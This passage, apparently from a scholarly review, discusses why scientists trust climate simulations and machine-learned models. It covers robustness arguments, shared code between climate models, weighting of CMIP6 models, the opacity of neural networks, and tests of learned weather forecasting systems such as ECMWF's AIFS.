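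On Schupbach's account, a new result supports the favoured hypothesis if that hypothesis leads us to expect it and a remaining rival leads us to expect the opposite. Agreement between two almost identical models can therefore be useful if they differ in the assumption that someone doubts.

Winsberg applied this account to climate models in 2018. Suppose a model has a climate sensitivity above 2 K. The result might be an artefact of the coarse grid, so modellers halve the spacing and run the model again. It might also come from the cloud formula, so they try another one. Each time the result survives, they can discard a rival explanation.

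Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, objects to this comparison because molecules push pollen grains around, whereas the real climate's sensitivity does not cause a program to produce a number. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, makes a similar point with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person's weight explains why they agree. But to explain why climate models agree, one has to add that the models are adequate for finding the answer, and not just by luck.

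Harris argues that two incompatible cloud formulas cause trouble here. If the difference between them matters, at most one of the models can be adequate, except by luck. If it doesn't, the models were bound to agree, and the second run adds nothing. She compares the scientist to a detective with two rooms of people. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder. In Room B, either everyone saw it or no one did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. A scientist who doesn't know whether the difference matters is like a detective who doesn't know which room this is, and Harris thinks Schupbach's account fails in that case too.

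That last step seems too quick. Before the second run, a scientist may seriously suspect that the result depends on the first cloud formula. If a different formula gives the same result, that suspicion becomes less plausible, which is the kind of progress Schupbach describes. Harris is right that the real climate's sensitivity may still be uncertain, because both formulas could have the same fault.

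Harris also allows that agreement in Room A can be good evidence, even though Schupbach's account does not explain why. If exactly one person in the room is a witness and the people have not colluded, then the more of them name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the witness does too. Researchers can investigate whether climate models have "colluded".

### Family trees

Climate models can have the same mistakes because they share code. In 2023 Peter Kuma and colleagues used the published literature to reconstruct the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which were included in the third, fifth or sixth phase of CMIP. They focused on the atmosphere and found 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar climate sensitivity and cloud feedbacks.

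Other researchers have looked at whether related models produce similar output. In 2011 David Masson and Reto Knutti grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were, and models from the same centre or with the same atmosphere code tended to be grouped together. In 2018 Julien Boé found that the more components two models shared, the closer their results were, and that even one shared component usually had a visible effect.

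Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that 24 models contained about as much separate information as eight independent ones. This was only partly because some came from the same centre, since models from different centres also had similar errors. A standard formula shows how easily this can happen. If every pair of n models has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent models:

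effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 24 models and a correlation of just 0.09, the effective number is 24 / 3.07, or about 8. Adding models hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 11 here.

Shared code is still an imperfect guide to shared errors. Most of the atmosphere code in the Norwegian model NorESM2 comes from CESM2, but by the usual method NorESM2's climate sensitivity is about 2.5 K, less than half of CESM2's. Its ocean is different and delays much of the warming. Tracing shared code also cannot reveal errors common to the whole field, because groups that have never exchanged code may use the same textbook formula or leave out a process that nobody knows how to represent.

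### Why an ensemble is not a random sample

A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the views of the whole electorate. Scientists can't do the same for an ensemble of climate models, because the models aren't a random sample. An ensemble contains whatever models the centres had the money and staff to build, and some centres submit several versions. The population being sampled is also unclear, since nobody can list all the models that scientists might reasonably have built. Each centre also tries to build the best model it can rather than explore the extremes, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the spread of the results.

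The conclusion scientists can draw from the spread of model results depends on how they assume the models relate to the real climate. Suppose 25 models give an average warming of 4 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If each result is the true warming plus an independent error, the average should be accurate to about 1/√25, or 0.2 °C. If the real Earth is instead like one more model in the group, its warming could easily differ from the average by 1 °C, and adding more models would not reduce that uncertainty.

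The philosopher Corey Dethier defends the use of statistics on ensembles. In a 2022 paper, he argued that random sampling is only one way to justify a statistical inference, and that the statistical assumptions need to accurately describe how the data relate to the quantity of interest. A technician with three thermometers can combine their readings using what is known about their errors, even if she didn't pick the thermometers at random. On this view, scientists have to check the assumptions case by case. For instance, when they estimate how much of past warming people caused, they can test whether the remaining differences between simulations and observations look like natural variability.

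This is a good defence of using statistics, though it does not show that the assumptions hold for a projection to 2100, where the errors are unknown.

Dethier also argues that critics of robustness are wrong to blame the models. He accepts that agreement is often weak evidence, but thinks the problem is relying on agreement when scientists could use the models in more informative ways. For example, five models with sensitivities between 2.1 and 2.5 K agree that the value is above 2 K, and so do five models with sensitivities between 3.5 and 4.5 K, so a report that mentions only the agreement leaves out the difference between the two sets.

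### The hot models of CMIP6

The problem became practical with the sixth phase of CMIP. In 2020 Zelinka and colleagues reported that climate sensitivity ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 K across 27 of its models and exceeded 4.5 K in ten of them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had given 1.5 to 4.5 K as the likely range for the real climate in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 K and gave 2 to 5 K as the very likely range. In 2022 Hausfather and colleagues counted ten out of 55 models with sensitivities above 5 K, the top of the very likely range.

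These were not ten separate pieces of evidence for high sensitivity, because some of the models are related. Two of the models above 5 K, Britain's HadGEM3 and UKESM1, use the same atmosphere model. Another two, CESM2 and E3SM, share an ancestor and a scheme for turbulence and shallow convection. When Kuma and colleagues gave less weight to models with many relatives, the difference in sensitivity between the fifth and sixth phases shrank.

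In its 2013 report, the IPCC based its range for warming by the end of the century on the spread of the models. By 2021 it had better evidence about climate sensitivity from the physics of individual processes, measured warming and ancient climates. This evidence made the highest values look improbable, and many of the hot models had also overestimated warming in recent decades. The IPCC therefore stopped using the raw spread for global temperature. It combined CMIP6 projections adjusted to fit observed warming with results from a simple climate model set to the assessed range of sensitivity.

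The hot models remained useful for other purposes. Scientists can include them when asking what the climate will be like at 2 °C of warming, rather than in 2080, because a hot model simply reaches that level sooner. The IPCC also used some models with high warming to describe unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

### Weighting the models

Another option is to keep every model but count some more than others. In 2007 the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) considered robust measures for this purpose to be at an early stage. Ten years later Knutti and colleagues proposed a scheme that lowers a model's weight if it fits observations badly or closely resembles other models:

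weight = exp(−D²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−S²/σ_S²)]

D is the model's distance from observations, S is its distance from another model, and the sum runs over all the other models. The researchers choose σ_D and σ_S, which control how strict the scheme is.

Suppose models A and B are identical and project 5 °C of warming, while C differs from both and projects 3 °C. The plain average is 4.3 °C. Counting A and B as half a model each lowers it to 4 °C. If C also fits observations better, with D = 0.5σ_D where A and B have D = σ_D, the weights become about 0.18, 0.18 and 0.78, and the weighted average falls to 3.6 °C.

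In 2020 Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied this approach to 33 CMIP6 models. The table compares their results with the IPCC's assessment for the same scenario of very high emissions, as warming from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100:

| Method | Central estimate (°C) |
|---|---|
| 33 models, equal weights | 4.1 |
| Same models, weighted | 3.7 |
| IPCC assessment, 2021 | 3.5 |

Brunner's team tested the weights by treating simulations from older models as if they were observations of the real world. They calculated weights from a model's simulated past and checked the weighted projections against its simulated future. On average, these projections scored about 17% better than unweighted ones. This shows that the method can work if the real climate behaves like one of the models, but the test cannot detect an error that all the models share.

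Andreas Weigel and colleagues also warned in 2010 that weighting models equally may be safer, because poorly chosen weights can lose more information than good ones gain. Brunner's team judged models partly by their warming since 1980. Critics worry that this favours any model whose developers tuned it to past warming, and that it unfairly penalises a model if the real sea surface happened to warm in a pattern that temporarily held down global temperature.

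Weights that suit global temperature may also be wrong for other questions. In 2024 Ranjini Swaminathan and colleagues found little or no connection between a model's climate sensitivity and its projections of heavy rain, drought and fire weather in most regions. They argued that leaving out the hot models could therefore make people underestimate the risks.

### The next ensemble

New observations can also change which models look doubtful. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared models with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, which grew from 2001 to 2023. Models with low climate sensitivity, especially below 2.5 K, failed to reproduce this trend. Removing only hot models could therefore bias an ensemble toward low sensitivity.

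The seventh phase of CMIP will provide new models to compare. In 2025, Forrest Hoffman and colleagues described a system for checking the models' output against observations soon after centres publish it, so users should learn about a model's faults earlier than they did in the sixth phase. The plans also put more emphasis on runs in which each model calculates the concentration of carbon dioxide from emissions. Two models with the same climate sensitivity can then disagree about warming because their forests and oceans absorb different amounts of carbon. Scientists will have to separate the effects of carbon uptake and climate sensitivity before comparing the spread in warming with that of earlier phases.

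If the new models' sensitivities cluster around 3 K, that may not be independent support for the IPCC's best estimate of 3 K. Modellers know that figure and can tune a model towards it, as the team in Hamburg did.

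## Which grounds of trust learned models keep and which they lose

Even a heavily tuned climate model contains equations that someone chose for a reason. In a learned model, people choose the data, the architecture and the training method, and training sets the parameters. Each ground for trusting simulations holds only under certain conditions, and learned models meet some of these conditions better than simulations do and others hardly at all.

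### Verification

Grid tests require a fixed equation whose solution the model should converge to, and a learned model usually has no such equation. A larger network or more training data may improve its predictions, but they have no known solution to approach, so nobody can calculate an order of accuracy.

Programmers can still check the training code. At each step the code calculates how fast the error changes with each parameter, and programmers can check this rate by changing a parameter slightly and measuring how much the error changes. Suppose the error is (2w − 3)² and the parameter w is 1. Raising w to 1.01 gives an error of 0.9604, and lowering it to 0.99 gives 1.0404. The rate is therefore −0.08 / 0.02 = −4, and code that gives any other figure has a bug. Programmers can also rerun a trained network with more digits in each number to see how much rounding affects the results.

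The same correct code can, however, produce different networks. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, explain that small differences in the random starting parameters or the training data can change the course of training considerably. Developers can repeat the training many times and study how the results vary, much as climate modellers rerun a simulation when rounding affects the simulated weather.

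Emulators are easier to check, because researchers can run the original simulation on any input they doubt and compare the answers.

### Warrant from theory

Conservation laws give us a reason to trust parts of a climate model, but not a network trained only on observations. The network may have learned a relation that always holds, or one that held only while the data were collected.

Developers can build some theory into a learned model. If the heating and cooling a network predicts at different heights should add up to zero but add up to 3 watts per square metre, a final step can subtract the excess. The network then conserves energy for every input, though it may still predict heating at the wrong height.

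A network can also learn theory from simulated training data, but only as far as the examples reflect it, and it learns the simulation's errors too. Kawamleh notes in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* (2021) that one well-known network was trained on a detailed cloud simulation that still relied on tuned formulas for droplets and small-scale turbulence.

People have to decide what to measure and which measurements to give the network, and these choices can matter a great deal, as they do for clouds. Some enthusiasts nevertheless think machine learning needs no theory because the data are enough on their own. The philosopher Mel Andrews points out that people once made similar claims for statistical methods.

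### Validation and tuning

Developers can often test a learned model on thousands of cases with known answers, so they can recognise wrong outputs far more easily than climate modellers can. But the test cases usually come from the same source as the training data, so they may not resemble the cases the model is later used on.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives two reasons why high accuracy on test data is not enough to justify trusting a network. In many fields, extreme events are so varied that even a large test set misses most kinds. And networks that do equally well on the test data can behave very differently in use, as Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020. Duede adds that the general track record of deep learning (training networks with many layers) is little evidence of how reliable a particular network is, partly because nobody knows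 how many attempts failed.

A network may also pass its tests for the wrong reason. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how a network might label a medical image as cancer because of non-medical information in the picture. If the test images contain the same information, the tests won't reveal the mistake.

A good fit to the training data is little reason to trust a model with millions of adjustable parameters. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard neural networks could learn to match photographs to their labels almost perfectly, even when the labels had been assigned at random. Developers routinely test a learned model on data held back from training instead. Climate modellers can hardly do the same with the temperature record, because they have all seen it.

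But test data become less reliable the more a developer uses them. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks that are all really 80% accurate and tries each on 100 separate test cases. By luck, the best will typically score about 87%. The developer needs fresh data to find out that this network is no better than the others. Consecutive days of weather are alike, so developers usually hold back whole years for testing instead of scattered days.

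### Tracing errors

Scientists could trace part of CESM2's high climate sensitivity to a cap on ice crystals because a particular piece of code imposed that cap. A neural network's parameters have no assigned meaning, so changing one rarely reveals which process is at fault.

Researchers can still find out what information a network uses by removing some of it. Boge and Grünke describe how Spencer Chang and colleagues did this in 2018 with a network that distinguished simulated collisions producing a hypothetical particle from background collisions. They reweighted the collisions so that the combined mass of the outgoing particles no longer differed between the two groups. The network's score fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, so it had been relying on the mass. For another version of the hypothetical particle, the score stayed above 0.6 until they also removed information about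 the outgoing particles' directions. The method worked well because the physicists already knew which quantities to try.

In a hybrid model, scientists can replace the whole learned component with a conventional formula and see whether an error disappears. To go further, they need to find out what the component has learned. *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) reports doing this for networks that predict cloud cover. The networks used how relative humidity changes with height, which earlier formulas neglected. The researchers condensed what the networks had learned into a ten-parameter equation that performs about as well as deep learning and that modellers can examine term by term.

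### Agreement

If ten networks with different starting parameters agree, their answer is probably not an accident of one training run. But they may all have learned the same mistake from the same data. Most global learned weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre makes by combining observations with a conventional model, so even networks from competing companies may share its errors.

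Disagreement between networks can be more informative than agreement. If networks agree on the test data but give different answers for a new input, the training data did not determine the answer for that input.

### Whether the opacity is new

Philosophers disagree about whether these differences amount to a new problem. Boge and Grünke trace the opacity of particle-physics simulations mainly to their complexity. Physicists can reduce this opacity by dividing up the work and testing the parts. For example, they run automatic daily tests on the components of ATLAS's simulation code, both separately and together. A network is also opaque because of how it is trained. The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters over thousands of rounds, and the finished network contains no record of the steps.

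Someone with enough time could replay a network's training and still not know what it had learned. In a 2014 study by Pierre Baldi and colleagues, networks with five hidden layers searched simulated collisions for a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson. Given only basic measurements, they did better than simpler networks that also had quantities physicists had derived, such as the masses of intermediate particles. The physicists got better results but had less idea which physical relations produced them. Boge later argued that opacity about what a network has learned, as distinct from how it learned, does not reduce to the opacity of simulations. In their earlier paper, Boge and Grünke were more cautious, holding that all these kinds of opacity have counterparts in science without computers.

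Humphreys calls a related problem representational opacity. In a climate model, a programmer decides which variable stands for humidity, but a network forms its own representations. People have to infer what these are, and each may be spread over many units. In Ratti's example of brain scans, a psychiatrist might tell a program to use the thickness of the cortex, but a network can construct features that match no concept in psychiatry. Humphreys feared such systems would push scientists out of science. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic, because scientists still control other important parts of a machine-learning system.

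Duede asks what kind of reliability a network could have, and compares it with three familiar things:

- A Geiger counter is reliable because radiation physically causes its signal. Users can depend on such instruments without understanding them, as early astronomers did with telescopes. No comparable process connects a network's output to the world.
- A simulation is reliable because scientists know which principles its procedure applies and when these hold. With a network they know the arithmetic, but not what principles it amounts to, if any.
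- An expert is reliable because someone can check the reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but other mathematicians can read the proof. If a network has reasons, nobody can evaluate them in this way.

Duede concludes that trust in networks can be justified, but in a new way that philosophers have yet to work out. Experiments on the networks themselves, like the one with the reweighted collisions, are one promising source of justification.

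This comparison makes simulations look better understood than many of them are. Duede argues that their procedures are not really opaque, since people could in theory carry them out by hand and can justify them by established principles. That describes the aluminium bar well, but not a climate model with tuned cloud formulas and code that nobody fully understands. The contrast with learned models still holds for the parts of a simulation that rest on known laws.

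### Missing evidence

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a network is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than the network's complexity. Schelling's model of segregation had the same problem, even though it is simple enough to run with coins. To understand real cities with it, researchers needed evidence that people move because of preferences like those in the model.

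Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help them understand why certain moles need treatment.

Another network, called Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 diseases. It predicted many of them well but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests did not help identify who would develop it. The network may therefore rely on doctors' decisions as well as signs of disease.

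The third network used photographs from dating sites to predict whether people were gay or straight. Given five pictures of each person, it correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation. But the photographs also showed grooming and self-presentation, so the network's accuracy was little evidence for the theory.

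The comparison gives good reason to think that opacity alone does not determine how much people can learn from a network. But Sullivan is writing about understanding, which a reliable network may not provide. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding, and that explaining something with a network requires understanding the network better.

Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, compares learned models with Monte Carlo simulations. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice, so opacity need not rule out a method. But physicists could rely on a theorem that the random error of a Monte Carlo estimate normally shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. Nothing comparable guarantees that a network will be right in conditions unlike its training data.

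### Learned clouds in a warmer climate

Cloud formulas, the weakest part of conventional climate models, are a good test of these views.

In 2018 Stephan Rasp, Michael Pritchard and Pierre Gentine trained a nine-layer network on about a year of output from a model that placed a detailed cloud simulation in every column of air. The 140 million training examples came from an imaginary planet without continents. The researchers put the network into a climate model in place of the conventional formulas, and the combined model reproduced the average climate of the detailed model well. One of them told State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site, that machine learning could improve predictions of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases.

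The network handled changes in sea temperature of up to 3 K. At 4 K, the band of heavy rain near the equator became washed out, and unrealistic patterns developed in the air above. Rasp's team concluded that the network could not handle temperatures higher than those in its training data.

Kawamleh thinks the network failed because it does not represent the processes that make clouds. A conventional formula contains assumptions about these processes, and scientists can test those assumptions separately. For example, some formulas included the assumption that tall clouds form when the air is unstable, meaning that rising air keeps rising. A 1979 study found that convection was weaker when the air was more unstable, giving scientists reason to doubt models with that assumption. A network has no explicit assumption to test, so scientists can judge it only by how well its output fits.

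Kawamleh also argues that the network's good fit is weak evidence that it learned any physics. Modellers had tuned the detailed simulation to observations, and they then trained the network to match the simulation. Temperature was among the variables the network was trained on, so Kawamleh thinks a good fit was likely whether or not it had learned any physics. This answers the objection that the modellers tuned droplet formulas but judged the network on other things, such as average temperature.

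This is a strong argument against trusting a learned cloud scheme in a warmer climate just because it works in the present one, but it doesn't show that the lack of an explicit process caused the failure. Suppose clouds form when relative humidity exceeds 80%, and a network learns only from air at 20 °C, which can hold about 17.3 grams of water vapour per cubic metre. If its input is the amount of vapour, it can learn to predict clouds above 13.8 grams. This rule will also fit held-out data at 20 °C. But air at 24 °C can hold 21.8 grams, so there the network will predict clouds at a relative humidity of only 63%. A network given relative humidity instead would learn the 80% threshold and be right at both temperatures.

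Neither network represents how a droplet forms. The better one works because physicists know which variable matters. In 2024, Tom Beucler and colleagues showed that rescaling inputs in this way helps real cloud networks in warmer simulated climates. Rasp's team had already found another remedy. A network trained on both the original climate and one 4 K warmer could handle the climates in between.

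In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan also questions whether a model has to resemble a process to represent it. A photograph with inverted colours looks less like the person, but anyone who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions from it as from the original. By this standard, a network could represent clouds if scientists knew how to translate what it had learned into claims about them. The ten-parameter equation for cloud cover comes close to such a translation, but nobody has one for most networks.

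Conventional formulas are less firmly based on physics than Kawamleh's contrast suggests. *Machine learning and the quest for objectivity in climate model parameterization* (Jebeile, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes the convection formulas of the 1960s as largely ad hoc adjustments to keep models numerically stable. Later formulas usually drew more on the physics of rising and sinking air, but experts still had to choose simplifications and parameter values. Choosing a network's inputs and training data also takes expert judgement.

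The two-network example supports Sullivan, because the networks are equally opaque but differ in the evidence that their rules will hold in warmer air. But it also shows why opacity matters in practice. Anyone who could read the first network's rule would see the problem at once, whereas with a real network, scientists have to suspect the problem and find warmer data to test the network on.

Climate modellers disagree about whether machine learning should replace physical formulas. Jebeile and colleagues call those who use it only to tune the formulas "conservatives", and those who replace the formulas with networks "progressives". *Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning* takes the conservative side, arguing that keeping physical parameterisations is key to reliable projections. Heuer (2026) includes work on a compromise, a hybrid model that mixes learned and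 conventional convection schemes according to the learned scheme's confidence, which should help when conditions go beyond the training data.

Slashdot's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* reports that Tapio Schneider's group at Caltech uses machine learning to adjust cloud parameters within physical equations, while Chris Bretherton's group at the Allen Institute for AI trained a network, ACE2, on 50 years of atmospheric data, largely without such equations. Those 50 years include no climate 4 K warmer than today's, so scientists need a simulation to train or test a network on one, and they then have to trust how that simulation represents clouds.

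## What tests of learned models in weather, climate and astrophysics have found

Forecasters can test a learned weather model as often as a conventional one, by comparing each forecast with the weather a few days later. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned model called AIFS as part of its official service since 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours from now, and then uses that prediction as the next input. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. ECMWF trained the network first on ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather, and then on its analyses,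 the weather maps from which its forecasts start.

### Scores in daily use

In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble version of AIFS, which produces many different forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that both versions were more accurate than their physics-based counterparts for most variables. The figure for ocean waves comes from *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, and applies to the version ECMWF introduced in May 2026.

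| Forecast | Learned model compared with physics-based model |
|---|---|
| Most variables, several days ahead | errors 5–15% smaller |
| Rainfall, several days ahead | about 10% better, a gain of half a day to a day |
| Height of ocean waves | errors about 10% smaller |
| Position of tropical cyclones | much better |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | worse, because forecast storms are too weak |

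The results for wind near the ground are mixed. ECMWF's advisory committee judged AIFS to be ahead, especially over Europe. But ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the physics-based ensemble did better than the learned one when both were compared with weather stations. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) also reports that the physics-based ensemble is better for wind. The choice of reference data also affects the scores. For the first few days, the learned ensemble can look worse when ECMWF scores it against analyses from the physics-based system, but not against stations and weather balloons.

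The physics-based system also keeps improving. An upgrade in November 2024 gave its ensemble's upper-air forecasts their largest single gain since 2011. For this reason, *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) advises researchers to specify the version of the model they compared as well as its name.

### Why a blurred forecast scores well

Suppose a shower will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, each equally likely. A forecast that puts the whole shower over one town is right half the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 10 mm in both towns, which meteorologists call a double penalty. This forecast's average squared error is (0 + 100) / 2 = 50. A forecast of 5 mm for both towns is always wrong by 5 mm in each, so its squared error is only 25.

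Developers have trained many weather networks to minimise squared error, which encourages this kind of blurring. A World Meteorological Organization project has measured the effect. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten physics-based models, six learned ones and three hybrids from eleven institutions. The protocol calls for 122 ten-day forecasts, starting three days apart throughout 2024. The organisers chose that year because many developers had trained their networks on data up to 2022.

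For temperature about 5.5 kilometres up, most of the learned models were about as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based model, which was the best of its kind, and ECMWF's own network was more accurate. After the seventh day, a network from the China Meteorological Administration had the smallest errors of all. To find out how much detail the forecasts had lost, the researchers compared their kinetic energy with that of the real atmosphere, separately for patterns of each size:

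γ = √(average of E(forecast) / E(analysis))

If the forecasts contain on average a quarter of the real energy in patterns of a given size, γ is 0.5, and winds on that scale are about half as strong as they should be. All six learned models had too little energy in patterns smaller than about 2,000 kilometres. In the Chinese network the shortfall began at about 8,000 kilometres, so its small errors after the seventh day came largely from leaving out what it could not predict.

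This resembles the problem with tuning. If developers trained a network to minimise squared error, a small squared error is weak evidence that its forecasts are realistic in other respects. Clare and colleagues also found that air in the second version of AIFS rose near the equator and sank in the subtropics at realistic speeds, which it had not done before, but this did not directly improve the scores.

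Each hybrid in the comparison runs a physics-based model and keeps adjusting its largest weather patterns, those over 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres, towards a learned model's forecast. The Canadian and British hybrids were as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based model, and their small-scale variation was much more realistic than that of the learned models that guided them. Their typical temperature error was 0.1 to 0.2 K larger than those learned models', probably because the hybrids blurred their forecasts less.

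Developers can also change what they train for. ECMWF trains its ensemble with a score that compares all the forecasts with the outcome:

CRPS = average |forecast − outcome| − ½ × average |forecast − forecast|

The second average runs over all pairs of forecasts, including each forecast paired with itself. Suppose an ensemble for one of the two towns has two forecasts, 0 and 10 mm. Its average error is 5 mm whether the town gets 0 or 10 mm of rain. The average difference between its forecasts is also 5 mm, so its score is 5 − 5/2 = 2.5. If both forecasts are 5 mm, the score is 5 − 0 = 5. A lower score is better, so blurring the forecasts no longer improves the score.

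### When the inputs change

AIFS starts from analyses that the physics-based system helps to produce, so a change in that system changes the inputs to AIFS. According to ECMWF (2026), AIFS performed very well at first but later produced blobs of false rain far from any weather system, a fault its developers called "rain pox". One cause was that an upgrade of the physics-based system had altered the soil moisture values at the start of each forecast.

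A larger upgrade in May 2026 improved how the physics-based system represents snow on sea ice and how the ocean and atmosphere interact. The first version of AIFS did worse when it started from the new analyses, with near-ground temperature errors up to 20% larger. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* how ECMWF prepared a second version using about five months of trial data from the new system. Using only those data in the final stage of training did not work well, because the network either fitted them too closely or learned too little from them. Mixing them with older analyses worked better.

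Temperature forecasts for the Arctic were still as much as 30% worse than before when measured against the analyses. The trial data included only one month of northern winter, December 2024, so the network had few examples of the new treatment of snow on sea ice. Measured against observations, however, the learned ensemble still generally beat the physics-based one in the Arctic. ECMWF (2026) now expects that future upgrades of the physics-based system will probably require a new version of AIFS as well.

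A learned model's track record therefore depends on the system that supplies its inputs. Physics-based models may also need adjusting when their inputs change, but in WP-MIP all of them became more accurate when they started from ECMWF's analyses instead of their own centre's.

Developers can prevent some faults by design. Before it became operational, AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall. It also predicted more rain from convection than rain in total, although the first is part of the second. ECMWF added final layers that turn negative rainfall into zero and calculate convective rain as a fraction of the total:

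convective rain = total rain × fraction, with the fraction limited to between 0 and 1

If the network predicts 6 mm of total rain and a convective fraction of 1.3, the layer reduces the fraction to 1, so the convective rain is 6 mm. Moldovan and colleagues found that these layers also improved the rainfall forecasts, perhaps because the network no longer had to predict exactly zero on dry days. But such limits cannot catch every error, because a patch of false rain can satisfy both rules.

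### Idealised disturbances and chaos

Daily scores do not measure whether a network responds correctly to causes. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested this on Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei. They started from average conditions for a season, which never occur on a real day, and corrected the network's output to hold these conditions constant. Then they added one disturbance at a time.

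A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of winds that theory predicts, along with waves that spread to higher latitudes. A disturbance in the winter jet stream over the Pacific grew into realistic storms with fronts. When the researchers changed the pressure pattern without changing the wind, the two came back into balance within about six hours. An area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it started out strong enough. It did not when the researchers had removed all the moisture from the air, which is correct because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour.

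These tests use Franklin's strategy of intervening and looking for the expected effect. Passing them is better evidence that the network has learned some physics than a good forecast score is, because the network could not have copied the responses from similar days in its training data. But the expected effects mostly concerned pattern and timing, so a network could pass and still get the strength of a storm wrong.

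Pangu-Weather did badly on a different test, which looked at how small errors grow. In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster than large ones, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand, so making the initial error a thousand times smaller would gain ten days if errors of every size doubled daily, but only ten hours if the smallest errors doubled hourly. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig made tiny changes to the starting conditions and found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this rapid early growth. With changes as large as the usual uncertainty in weather observations, errors grew much as they do in physics-based models.

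The first result matters less for everyday forecasts than the second, but it matters for research on predictability. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Hakim searched for the starting conditions from which GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, would have made the best forecasts for 2020. These conditions reduced its ten-day errors by 86% on average, and its forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. They argued that the weather is predictable well beyond the usual limit of about two weeks. But the same conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's errors by at most 21%, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to GraphCast. If GraphCast also lacks the rapid growth of small errors, its long forecasts are weak evidence about the real limit.

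In WP-MIP, Canadian and American networks made better forecasts for days three to seven when they used ECMWF's analyses as starting conditions. Networks may benefit from more accurate inputs, or these two may only have done better with the kind of data they were trained on. The organisers plan to repeat the test with a German network not trained on ECMWF's data.

### Storms and records outside the training data

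In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether a network can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, which was first developed by Nvidia and academic partners. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. They then tested both on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

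The two versions were about equally accurate for the world's weather as a whole, but the one trained without strong cyclones greatly underestimated the strength of the category 5 storms, which would be a dangerous error in practice. Someone who looked only at average scores would not have known which version to use.

The researchers also trained versions on data that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean region. These versions had some success with category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. So the training data does not need to include strong storms from a particular place, as long as it includes enough from other places. This is encouraging for regions with short records, but it does not help with a storm stronger than any on Earth so far.

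In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based model with three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on real heat, cold and wind records beyond anything in the training period. The physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly every forecast range. The networks predicted temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and their errors were larger the further the weather exceeded the old record.

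Judging forecasts only on days that turned out extreme can favour a model that often predicts extremes. Here the networks also predicted too few records overall, so the choice of days cannot explain the whole result. The three networks date from 2022 and 2023, and newer models may do better, although AIFS still makes tropical cyclones too weak. Slides from ECMWF (2026) show that, outside the tropics, the learned ensemble typically made 10 to 20% fewer large errors in winter temperature five days ahead than the physics-based one. But a network can be good at avoiding large errors and still underestimate records.

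### Warmer climates

Tomorrow's weather usually falls within the range of the weather in a model's training data. Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations*, point out that this stops being true when greenhouse gases change the climate. Researchers therefore test learned models in simulations of a warmer world.

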